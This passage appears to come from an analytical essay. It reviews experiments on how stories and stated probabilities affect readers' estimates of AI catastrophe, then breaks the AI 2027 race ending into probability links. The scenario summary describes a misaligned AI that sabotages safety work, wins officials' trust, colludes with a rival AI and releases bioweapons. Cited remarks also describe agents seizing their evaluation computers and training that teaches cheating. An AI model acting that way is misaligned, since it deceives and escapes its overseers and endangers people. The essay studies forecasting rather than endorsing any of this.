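In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. He recalls that thousands of people panicked even though the broadcast included announcements that it was a drama. Two things weaken the comparison. Media historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic, and listeners who tuned in late could miss an announcement, whereas the memo's disclaimer was at the top of the page.

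### What experiments have found about stated uncertainty

We can't tell from markets or newspapers how much effect a disclaimer had, because nobody published the same story without one. Laboratory experiments allow that comparison, and those on stories gave little reason to rely on general warnings or on labels marking a story as fact or fiction. A stated probability gives readers more information they can use.

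In *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers Varying in Numeracy*, Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009) tested how people use the probability stated in a forecast of an event such as a terrorist attack. When the forecast was little more than the probability, people used it whether or not they were good with numbers. When the forecast also contained a narrative account of the evidence, more numerate readers kept using the probability, while less numerate readers relied more on the narrative. Printing "10–15%" at the top of the Citrini memo might therefore have helped more numerate readers a good deal and less numerate readers hardly at all.

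Writers may hesitate to give a probability or a range because they fear that admitting doubt will reduce readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty when the researchers stated it. Their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of as a numerical range. The figures were estimates of present facts, such as unemployment, so the result may not hold for a story about the next decade. Still, it suggests that giving a median as a year is better than describing it as "somewhat longer".

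Stated uncertainty can also protect a forecaster's reputation after a miss. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had people decide each night whether to pay for salting icy roads. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. Forecast errors also put them off less. But readers of AI scenarios can't learn what a 30% chance means over many nights, as these participants could, because they see only one decade play out.

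Harms expected people to look back on *AI 2027* and call it too fast, and he wished the writers had predicted that backlash more visibly. How far readers should mark the forecast down for a miss depends on the probability they think it gave. Suppose 2028 begins without AGI, and a sceptic had given AGI a 5% chance by then. If the team had given it 20%, the miss should lower a reader's odds favouring the team over the sceptic by about a sixth (0.80 / 0.95 is 0.84). A reader who took the title to mean 90% would cut those odds by almost nine-tenths.

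## What has been measured with readers of AI stories?

The experiments on stated uncertainty used terrorist threats, unemployment figures and icy roads. A few researchers have tested people's reactions to stories and arguments about AI itself. Most measured how worried people were, and only two of the studies described here asked for a numerical probability of disaster.

### Vivid stories and concern

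*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. Her team wrote short stories about AI risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the harm. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

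Concern rose whichever story people read, and it ended up higher among those who read about a single victim. The gap was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016), but it was only 0.06 points on the rating scale, which would be 1.5% of the range on a five-point scale. Readers found the single-victim stories more vivid, and the team attributed 0.04 of the 0.06 points to vividness and almost none to how controllable the risk seemed. But the team randomised the type of victim, not the vividness, so some readers may have found a story more vivid because it worried them more.

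Everyone in the experiment read a story, so nobody knows how much of the overall rise came from reading one. People who answer the same question before and after reading a frightening page may guess which way the researchers expect their answers to change.

Most of the stories came from news reports, which give readers some evidence that such harms happen. The most compelling story, about an AI-designed nerve agent, was invented and gave no such evidence. This result comes closest to showing how readers respond to a scenario, although they might have found nerve agents more alarming than chatbots in any kind of text.

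*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats or possible benefits, according to SciTechDaily. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the warnings of catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms. Headlines have no plot and hardly any detail, so part of a scenario's effect on readers may come from its subject, and multiplying the probabilities of the scenario's steps would not correct for that part.

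Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write stories about their own futures with an AI system as co-author. In one experiment, 1,007 people were asked to imagine the effects of cuts to science funding, and in the other, 894 people a cyberattack on satellites. Neither scenario was about AI. The system asked participants about their lives and wrote a personal opening, such as one about a specialist appointment 14 months away because of cuts to training grants. Participants then continued the story, for about six minutes in the first experiment, while the system suggested phrases they could accept or ignore.

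One comparison group read a ready-made story on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the co-writers scored than each group, in standard deviations. Closeness is how much the risk seemed to concern the participant's own life.

| Issue | Closeness, against reading a story | Closeness, against unrelated writing | Policy support, against reading a story | Policy support, against unrelated writing |
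|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite attacks | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Co-writing made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed policy views much more for satellites. A reader can therefore feel that a scenario could happen to them without changing their mind about anything else, and neither measure is a forecast. The comparison with reading is also uneven, because the two groups in the funding experiment thought about quite different events. The ready-made story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment.

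A reader could use the same method to write a future in which a scenario fails, which might make that future feel as close as the original. Each participant wrote only one version, so the experiments didn't test what happens when someone writes both.

### Arguments and stated probabilities

In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the physics department, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event. People estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges.

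Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each range. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 people chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. A median can jump a whole range when very few people cross a boundary. If 46 of the 89 had answered 60% or less beforehand, two of them moving above 60% would have been enough to shift it.

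The event had no control group, so the rise could partly reflect a wish to agree with the speaker or a second look at the question. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median before it was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the results from the 89 who answered both would overstate the effect. Soares was also a co-author of the paper. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, the possible social pressure and the limits of studying one event with one speaker.

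They also found that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident in them, and took this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But plausibility bias can also make a persuasive story raise both estimates and confidence, so we can't tell from the survey whether people were responding to good reasons or to the story's persuasiveness.

The people who knew least about the subject moved furthest.

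| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two of the ten experts changed their answer, so their fall means little. The pattern among the others could mean that newcomers are easily swayed, but sensible people would also behave this way, because someone hearing an argument for the first time should move further than someone who has already taken it into account. Similarly, in the funding experiment, co-writing changed the policy views only of people who knew little about the issue.

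Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how written passages affected specialists' views on AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Each rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Field chose one passage, from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, for its vivid picture of the near future. Another was by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and a third was by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth, a *WIRED* article on preventing the misuse of AI, served as a baseline because it didn't mention human-level AI or extinction.

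The experts became slightly more concerned, but the change could be chance, and the passages did not differ reliably in their effects. Field suggests that the experts had settled views that a short text could not shift, but the study was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If Ward's experiment had compared two groups of 22, its standard error would have been about 0.19 instead of 0.03, too large to detect a gap of 0.06. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, while *Situational Awareness* is as long as a short book.

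Field asked readers what they had found most implausible in the passage. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another rejected forecasts from trend lines because the same reasoning would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. These experts could evidently find objections, as could the state legislators who argued with the story about childcare. But Field asked everyone this question, so we can't tell from the answers whether thinking of objections changed anyone's view.

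Knowledge of AI is not consistently related to concern about it. Field found that experts who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more worried than those who didn't. At Harvard, people's familiarity with the arguments did not predict the estimates they gave before the talk. In *Study Report*, Travis M. surveyed 403 people for the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025 and found no relationship between how much they said they knew about AI and how concerned they were. Readers therefore can't correct an estimate just by asking whether they are experts.

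### Counterarguments beside the argument

An informal exercise described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* is the closest anyone has come to testing a correcting technique on readers of AI-risk material. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants gave the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then gave the probability again.

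In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. AI Impacts had not planned this as a test, and was puzzled that people often called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate. When counterarguments appeared, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If raising and lowering had been equally likely, a split at least that uneven among the 28 who changed their estimate would occur only about 1% of the time.

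AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and the shift reversed. In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the upward shift is less certain than the downward one.

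The comparison suggests that printing objections beside an argument can more than cancel its effect, which is a stronger result than Koriat and colleagues found when people wrote their own objections. But the people with and without counterarguments took part in different rounds, AI Impacts did not assign them at random, and the downward result comes from only 40 people.

The counterarguments may not have corrected anything either. After reading them, people gave lower estimates than they had before reading either side. That would be right if the objections were new to them and stronger than the argument, but the poll could not test this. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, commenting that most people expect AI to be good for the world.

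A control argument makes the numbers even harder to trust. It had the same introduction as the others, which promised an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third-worst of the eleven arguments at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. Some of the change in the other groups' estimates may therefore be noise, or a reaction to being told an argument was coming.

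The way people entered their estimates also affected the results. AI Impacts had some people type a number, others move a slider, and others press a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with buttons started with substantially lower estimates, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, which is unsurprising, since it is hard to set a slider to the same point twice. Readers who compare their estimates from before and after a scenario should therefore enter both the same way.

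Ranges can also exaggerate small changes. AI Impacts treated each range as roughly its geometric mean, so 1–5% became 2.2% and 5–25% became 11.2%. A person who moved from 4% to 6% would count as having risen by nine points. Kestin and Soares used midpoints, and their ranges in the middle of the scale were 20 points wide, so a two-point change across a boundary there could count as 20 points.

The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, which Kestin had collected from colleagues, but their estimates still rose. One possible reason is that Soares could reply, whereas AI Impacts left its counterarguments unanswered. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested adding a response to each one, which might cancel the effect of merely seeing an objection, or might just reverse the shift again. If readers move toward whichever side speaks last, listing objections would do much less to correct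 for a scenario's persuasiveness when its author answers them all at the end. As far as these studies show, no experiment on AI risk has varied which side speaks last.

### Failures that readers think of themselves

Readers who list objections can list only the ones they think of. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what they would miss. In August 2025, the researchers surveyed 960 people in the United States about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Each person read one of 24 situations, described in a sentence or two. In one, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for recipes. Half the versions ended there, and the people who read them described what might go wrong. The other half also described the failure, which in this case was a recipe that included a cereal with nuts but didn't warn about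 them.

People tended to name similar consequences whether or not they had read about the failure, such as physical injury for the nut recipe. The failures they thought of themselves were less varied. Invented facts were mentioned by 26.7% and poor answers by 27.8%, but few people mentioned malicious use or problems with how companies collect data, although both are common in published reports of AI incidents. Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the kinds of failure they meet when using chatbots, which 93% of the participants did.

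Readers who list ways an AI scenario could fail may write down several versions of one familiar problem. They may not notice what they left out, as with the missing branches of the fault tree.

The survey can't show whether describing a failure made it seem more likely, because the two groups judged different events. People who read about the failure judged how likely it was, while people who hadn't read about it judged an event they had just made up. Most people in both groups said "likely". Li and colleagues also didn't ask whether naming a failure changed anyone's confidence in the chatbot.

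### The missing trial

The table sets out what each study tested.

| Study | What people read, heard or wrote | What they reported | Correcting technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | Short stories about AI harms | Concern | None |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about AI | Concern | None |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Co-written stories about other risks | Closeness and policy support | None |
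| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion | Probability and confidence | None, though everyone heard counterarguments |
| Field | Short passages, some vivid | Agreement with nine statements | None |
| AI Impacts | Short arguments | Probability | Ready-made counterarguments, without random assignment |
| Li and colleagues | Situations of a sentence or two | Failures, consequences and their likelihood | Naming failures, but not its effect on confidence |

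A limited search found no trial in which people read a long AI scenario and then multiplied the probabilities of its steps, counted futures out of 100, did a premortem or listed ways it could fail, though one may exist. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used the frequency format to ask people how often an AI system would predict their choice if they played a game 100 times, but it did not use the format to correct for a story.

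These studies give some reason to think that short AI stories slightly increase concern, at least right after reading. They don't show that long scenarios raise probability estimates, or that any such rise is too large. When people gave probabilities, their estimates moved little on average, by about one percentage point after a short argument and six after an hour-long event. If a long scenario has a similar effect, a strong correction could easily overshoot. Someone who goes from 20% to 26% after reading and then halves the result ends at 13%, which is further from 20% than 26% was. A scenario that takes hours to read may well have a larger effect than a single argument, but nobody has measured how much larger.

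A useful trial would need at least three randomly assigned groups. One would give estimates without reading the scenario, another would read it first, and a third would read it and then use the technique before estimating. Without the first group, researchers could see that a technique lowered estimates, but not whether it had removed the story's effect or overcorrected. They should ask separately about the scenario's exact path and its outcome, since a technique ought to lower estimates for the path much more than for the outcome.

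If estimates vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. A trial with three groups would need nearly 1,200 people, about 800 of whom would have to read a very long text. The cost may be one reason nobody seems to have run one. Even this trial would show only whether the technique returned people's estimates to what they would have been without the story. Testing accuracy would require many scenarios whose outcomes are known within a few months.

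## What happens when the techniques are applied to one long AI scenario?

Without such a trial, a reader can still work through one scenario and see which of their choices matter most. This example uses the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which AI systems kill nearly everyone. The probabilities are illustrative round numbers that a thoughtful reader might pick, and other readers could defend very different ones.

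### Five links

The first step is to remove the details that the ending doesn't depend on. In AI Futures Project's race ending, an American company called OpenBrain has an AI system in March 2027 that codes better than any person, and the company runs 200,000 copies of it. Research on better training methods soon goes four times as fast as it would without AI, then ten times as fast by June and 50 times by September.

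By then OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. Researchers find circumstantial evidence that it is sabotaging safety work, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but leave the system misaligned. The president rejects China's offer of concessions in exchange for a pause. Agent-4's successor wins the trust of officials and generals, makes a secret bargain with China's leading AI system, and helps design the joint system that releases biological weapons in mid-2030.

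A reader can drop the theft of an earlier model by Chinese spies, the leaked memo and the drone swarms, since the ending could happen without them, and that leaves five links.

| Link | First pass | Second pass, given the earlier links | Futures left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the coding at the leading company by the end of 2027 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| This greatly speeds up AI research | 50% | 70% | 35 |
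| The resulting systems are misaligned, and ordinary safety training doesn't correct them | 50% | 60% | 21 |
| The company and its rivals race on | 50% | 80% | 17 |
| The takeover succeeds | 50% | 50% | 8 |
| All five | 3% | 8% | 8 |

On the first pass, the reader has no firm view and gives every link a 50% probability, which multiplies to 3%. The reader guessed each probability separately, so the result probably suffers from the multiple-stage fallacy.

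On the second pass, the reader imagines that the earlier links have already happened. If AI does all the coding, researchers no longer wait weeks for engineers to build an experiment, so faster research looks more than 50% likely. It still isn't certain, because experiments need computing power and somebody has to choose the right ones. If research then moves very fast, people have less time to check each new system. In the story, people need several days to check what Agent-3 produces in one day. And if the evidence of misalignment is ambiguous while a rival is close behind, a company will probably carry on. The earlier links give the reader no similar reason to move the takeover from 50%.

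Multiplying the probabilities now gives 8%. Out of 100 futures, AI automates coding too late in 50, research doesn't speed up much in 15, safety training works in 14, somebody stops the race in 4, and the takeover fails in about 9.

Wording the links requires choices. In the story, AI automates coding in March 2027, but the example allows until December because a delay of a few months would hardly change what follows. The misalignment and race links overlap unless the reader separates them carefully. A pause might give researchers time to repair Agent-4, so "not corrected" could mean either that the usual training failed or that nobody paused to try anything better. The misalignment link in the table uses only the first meaning, to avoid counting the chance of a pause twice.

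The five links are much vaguer than the story, so the 8% covers many futures that differ from it. The story as published, with its dates and votes, is far less likely.

### The routes the story leaves out

In the 50 futures where AI automates coding later, it may still take over afterwards. If it does in 10 of them, AI takes over in 18 of the 100 futures, and 8 of those follow the scenario's path.

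Takeover happens in 20% of the futures with late automation but only 17% of those with early automation, although an early start leaves people less time to prepare. This mismatch shows that the count is incomplete, because the reader has counted no takeovers among the 42 futures that begin on time and then leave the path. Some of those could also end in takeover, for example if research speeds up only modestly and it comes in 2035. If four of them do, the total number of takeovers rises to 22. The rest of the example uses the simpler count, so its takeover figures are minimums.

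Recent writing describes some of these other routes. In a series of lectures, reported in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano warned that an out-of-control swarm of AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. That would take far less patience than the race ending, where the AI systems spend years earning trust. He pointed to an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thought it followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for full control. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* begins instead with a four-way race in early 2027.

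Kokotajlo considers the exact story extremely unlikely. But he thinks the present course has about a 70% chance of ending in a catastrophe such as human extinction, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an interview report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

### Three reasons it might fail

For the premortem, the reader imagines that it is 2031, the story has not come true and people are still in control, then writes down three reasons why.

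**AI took longer to automate coding than the scenario predicted.** *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), by the scenario's own writers, compares how far each measure moved in reality with how far it moved in the story, and puts progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The story had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion by October 2025, rather than in June as the story predicted. Its annualised revenue, about $20 billion, slightly beat the predicted $18 billion.

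The graders reached 65% by giving each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. AI's effect on the speed of research scored badly, but one of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point.

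In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. The graders thought the story's early-2026 chapter on coding had held up very well. The mid-2026 chapter did worse. As far as they knew, China had not merged its companies' AI research, and they doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached the level of security the story gives OpenBrain. This was still the latest full grading on the AI Futures Project blog in late November.

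A reader can turn the pace into a date. The graders count 1.75 years from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to the point in the story where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If real progress runs at a fraction *r* of the story's pace, reaching that point takes 1.75 / *r* years. At 75% it happens in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Meeting the example's deadline, the end of 2027, requires a pace of at least 64%.

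So the grades alone suggest that AI will narrowly meet the deadline. But the graders didn't expect the pace to stay constant. In February they thought that slower growth in computing power and staff would delay full coding automation until about mid-2028. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median was also mid-2028, earlier than his previous figure of late 2029.

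Forecasters often measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a person would need. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, which is messier than a test. The tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI were much shorter than the scenario projects, and the gap grew between June and October 2026. The reader therefore lowers the coding link from 50% to 40%.

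**AI wrote the code, but research didn't go much faster.** A critic with experience in software development argues in *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* that organisations are limited more by relationships and procedures than by how quickly people write code, and that the hard part is knowing which features to write. In the scenario, most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute by June 2027. The critic finds this fairly plausible, but would place it decades later. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027.

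The scenario already partly accounts for this objection. In it, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best coders, each working at 30 times human speed, makes research only four times as fast, because other bottlenecks slow it down. The reader therefore lowers the estimate only from 70% to 60%.

**The AI systems couldn't win enough trust to take over.** The same critic points out that nobody has data on superhuman abilities, and counts three or four places where the story introduces science-fiction technology, including an AI system that is better than any person at making itself look good. The writers anticipate this objection and say their plot would still work if the system were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. That is a fair answer on persuasion, but the takeover also depends on generals handing over weapons and on rival AI systems keeping a bargain. The reader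 lowers the probability of the takeover link from 50% to 40%.

Some of the critic's other objections don't change any estimate. The White House might well need more than a month to form a committee and hold a vote, but Agent-4 would keep running in the meantime. It also matters little that the AI system had options other than biological weapons, because the takeover link doesn't specify a weapon.

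### One changed link

Suppose two members of the committee change their minds, and it votes 6–4 to stop using Agent-4. The reader has already allowed for four futures in which somebody stops the race, so this version should change the estimate only if it makes stopping look easier or harder than they had thought.

In the story, the people who want to continue argue that China is only two months behind. In August, the graders put the real gap at about seven months, which would make a pause less frightening. But in February they had found the leading American companies zero to two months apart, while the story puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. If OpenBrain paused alone, another American company could soon have a system as capable as Agent-4 and perhaps as badly misaligned.

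In the scenario's more hopeful ending, the president deals with this problem by using emergency powers to effectively shut down the trailing American projects. A retelling with a different vote therefore needs a second change. The reader lowers their estimate for the race link from 80% to 75%.

| Link | Second pass | After the premortem and the changed link |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 40% |
| Faster research | 70% | 60% |
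| Misalignment | 60% | 60% |
| Race | 80% | 75% |
| Takeover | 50% | 40% |
| Path | 8% | 4% |

The path has lost half its probability, but the probability of the outcome falls much less. There are now 60 futures with late automation instead of 50, and if a fifth of them still end in takeover, they contribute 12. But the doubt about winning trust also applies to late takeovers, so the reader lowers that share from 20% to 16%, which gives about 10. The probability of the outcome is then 14 in 100, down from 18. A delay mostly moves futures from the path to the later routes, whereas a reason to think that takeovers fail makes takeover less likely in both groups.

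### Looking for reasons it might succeed

All four changes so far lowered an estimate, and a premortem encourages changes in that direction. The reader now imagines the opposite outcome, that AI systems have taken over by 2031, and asks what the earlier analysis missed.

The strongest new evidence came in November 2026 from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI was progressing there very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Kokotajlo responded that the "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid progress driven by AI's work on AI, would apparently happen "in 2027 after all".

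The measure was performance on well-specified tests, which Naam distrusts. Anthropic also redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. But METR and Naam could both be right, because Naam used little data from Anthropic, and the coding link requires only one company to succeed.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecast timelines should become shorter but worries in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, but not by much. The reader's estimates of 40% for coding and 60% for faster research multiply to 24% for a similar outcome.

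So the reader returns the probability for coding to 50% and raises the one for faster research to 65%. The probability of the path rises back from 4% to 6%. The probability of the outcome stays at 14%, because the futures that rejoin the path come from the late-automation group, where some would have ended in takeover anyway.

### Where two careful readers would differ

A reader who doubts the story and one who fears it could both follow this procedure without a mistake.

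| | Doubtful reader | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 70% |
| Faster research | 50% | 85% |
| Misalignment | 40% | 80% |
| Race | 70% | 90% |
| Takeover | 20% | 80% |
| Path | 0.6% | 34% |
| Takeover if coding comes later | 3% | 50% |
| Outcome | 3% | 49% |

Their estimates for the whole path differ by a factor of about 60, although their estimates for any single link differ by at most a factor of four. They disagree least about the race.

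People looking at the same records can disagree about when coding will be automated. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that coding would count as automated at about 20 times normal speed. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. But Anthropic's staff had estimated in April that they were four times as fast, and their surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Starting from those figures in August, the gain has to grow from 3 to 19, which takes nine months and leads to May 2027. Staff at an AI company may overrate their own tools, but nobody knows by how much.

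Since August, AI Futures Project has assumed in these forecasts that AI progresses as fast as technically possible and that governments do not slow it down. A reader who borrows its dates therefore needs to allow for a slowdown separately. If they do so in the coding link, the race link should cover only cases where no such slowdown has occurred.

Readers could also disagree about what "greatly" means. One might accept the doubled pace that METR found, while another might require the story's tenfold speed-up. With the lower threshold, research is more likely to speed up "greatly", but a takeover is less likely to follow because people would have more time to react.

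The misalignment and takeover estimates have less evidence behind them. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. In the example, if racing were certain and AI had already sped up research, misalignment at 60% and takeover at 40% would give 24%. His figure includes routes that the five links leave out, so the two don't strictly conflict, but a reader who accepts it would have to raise at least one estimate. He argues that training rewards systems for high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. The scenario's writers allow that the systems that first automate research may still reason in mostly honest English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice.

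The chance of takeover after late automation deserves more thought than it got in the example. The reader made five careful estimates for the path but only one quick guess for the later routes, and that guess supplied 10 of the 18 futures that ended in the original outcome. A reader who cares mainly about the outcome should break the later group into links as well.

By January 2028 both readers will know whether AI automated coding on time. If it did, and they changed nothing else, the doubtful reader's estimate for the path would rise to about 3% and the worried reader's to 49%. The estimates would still differ by a factor of 17, mostly because the readers disagree about what the AI systems would want and whether people could stop them.
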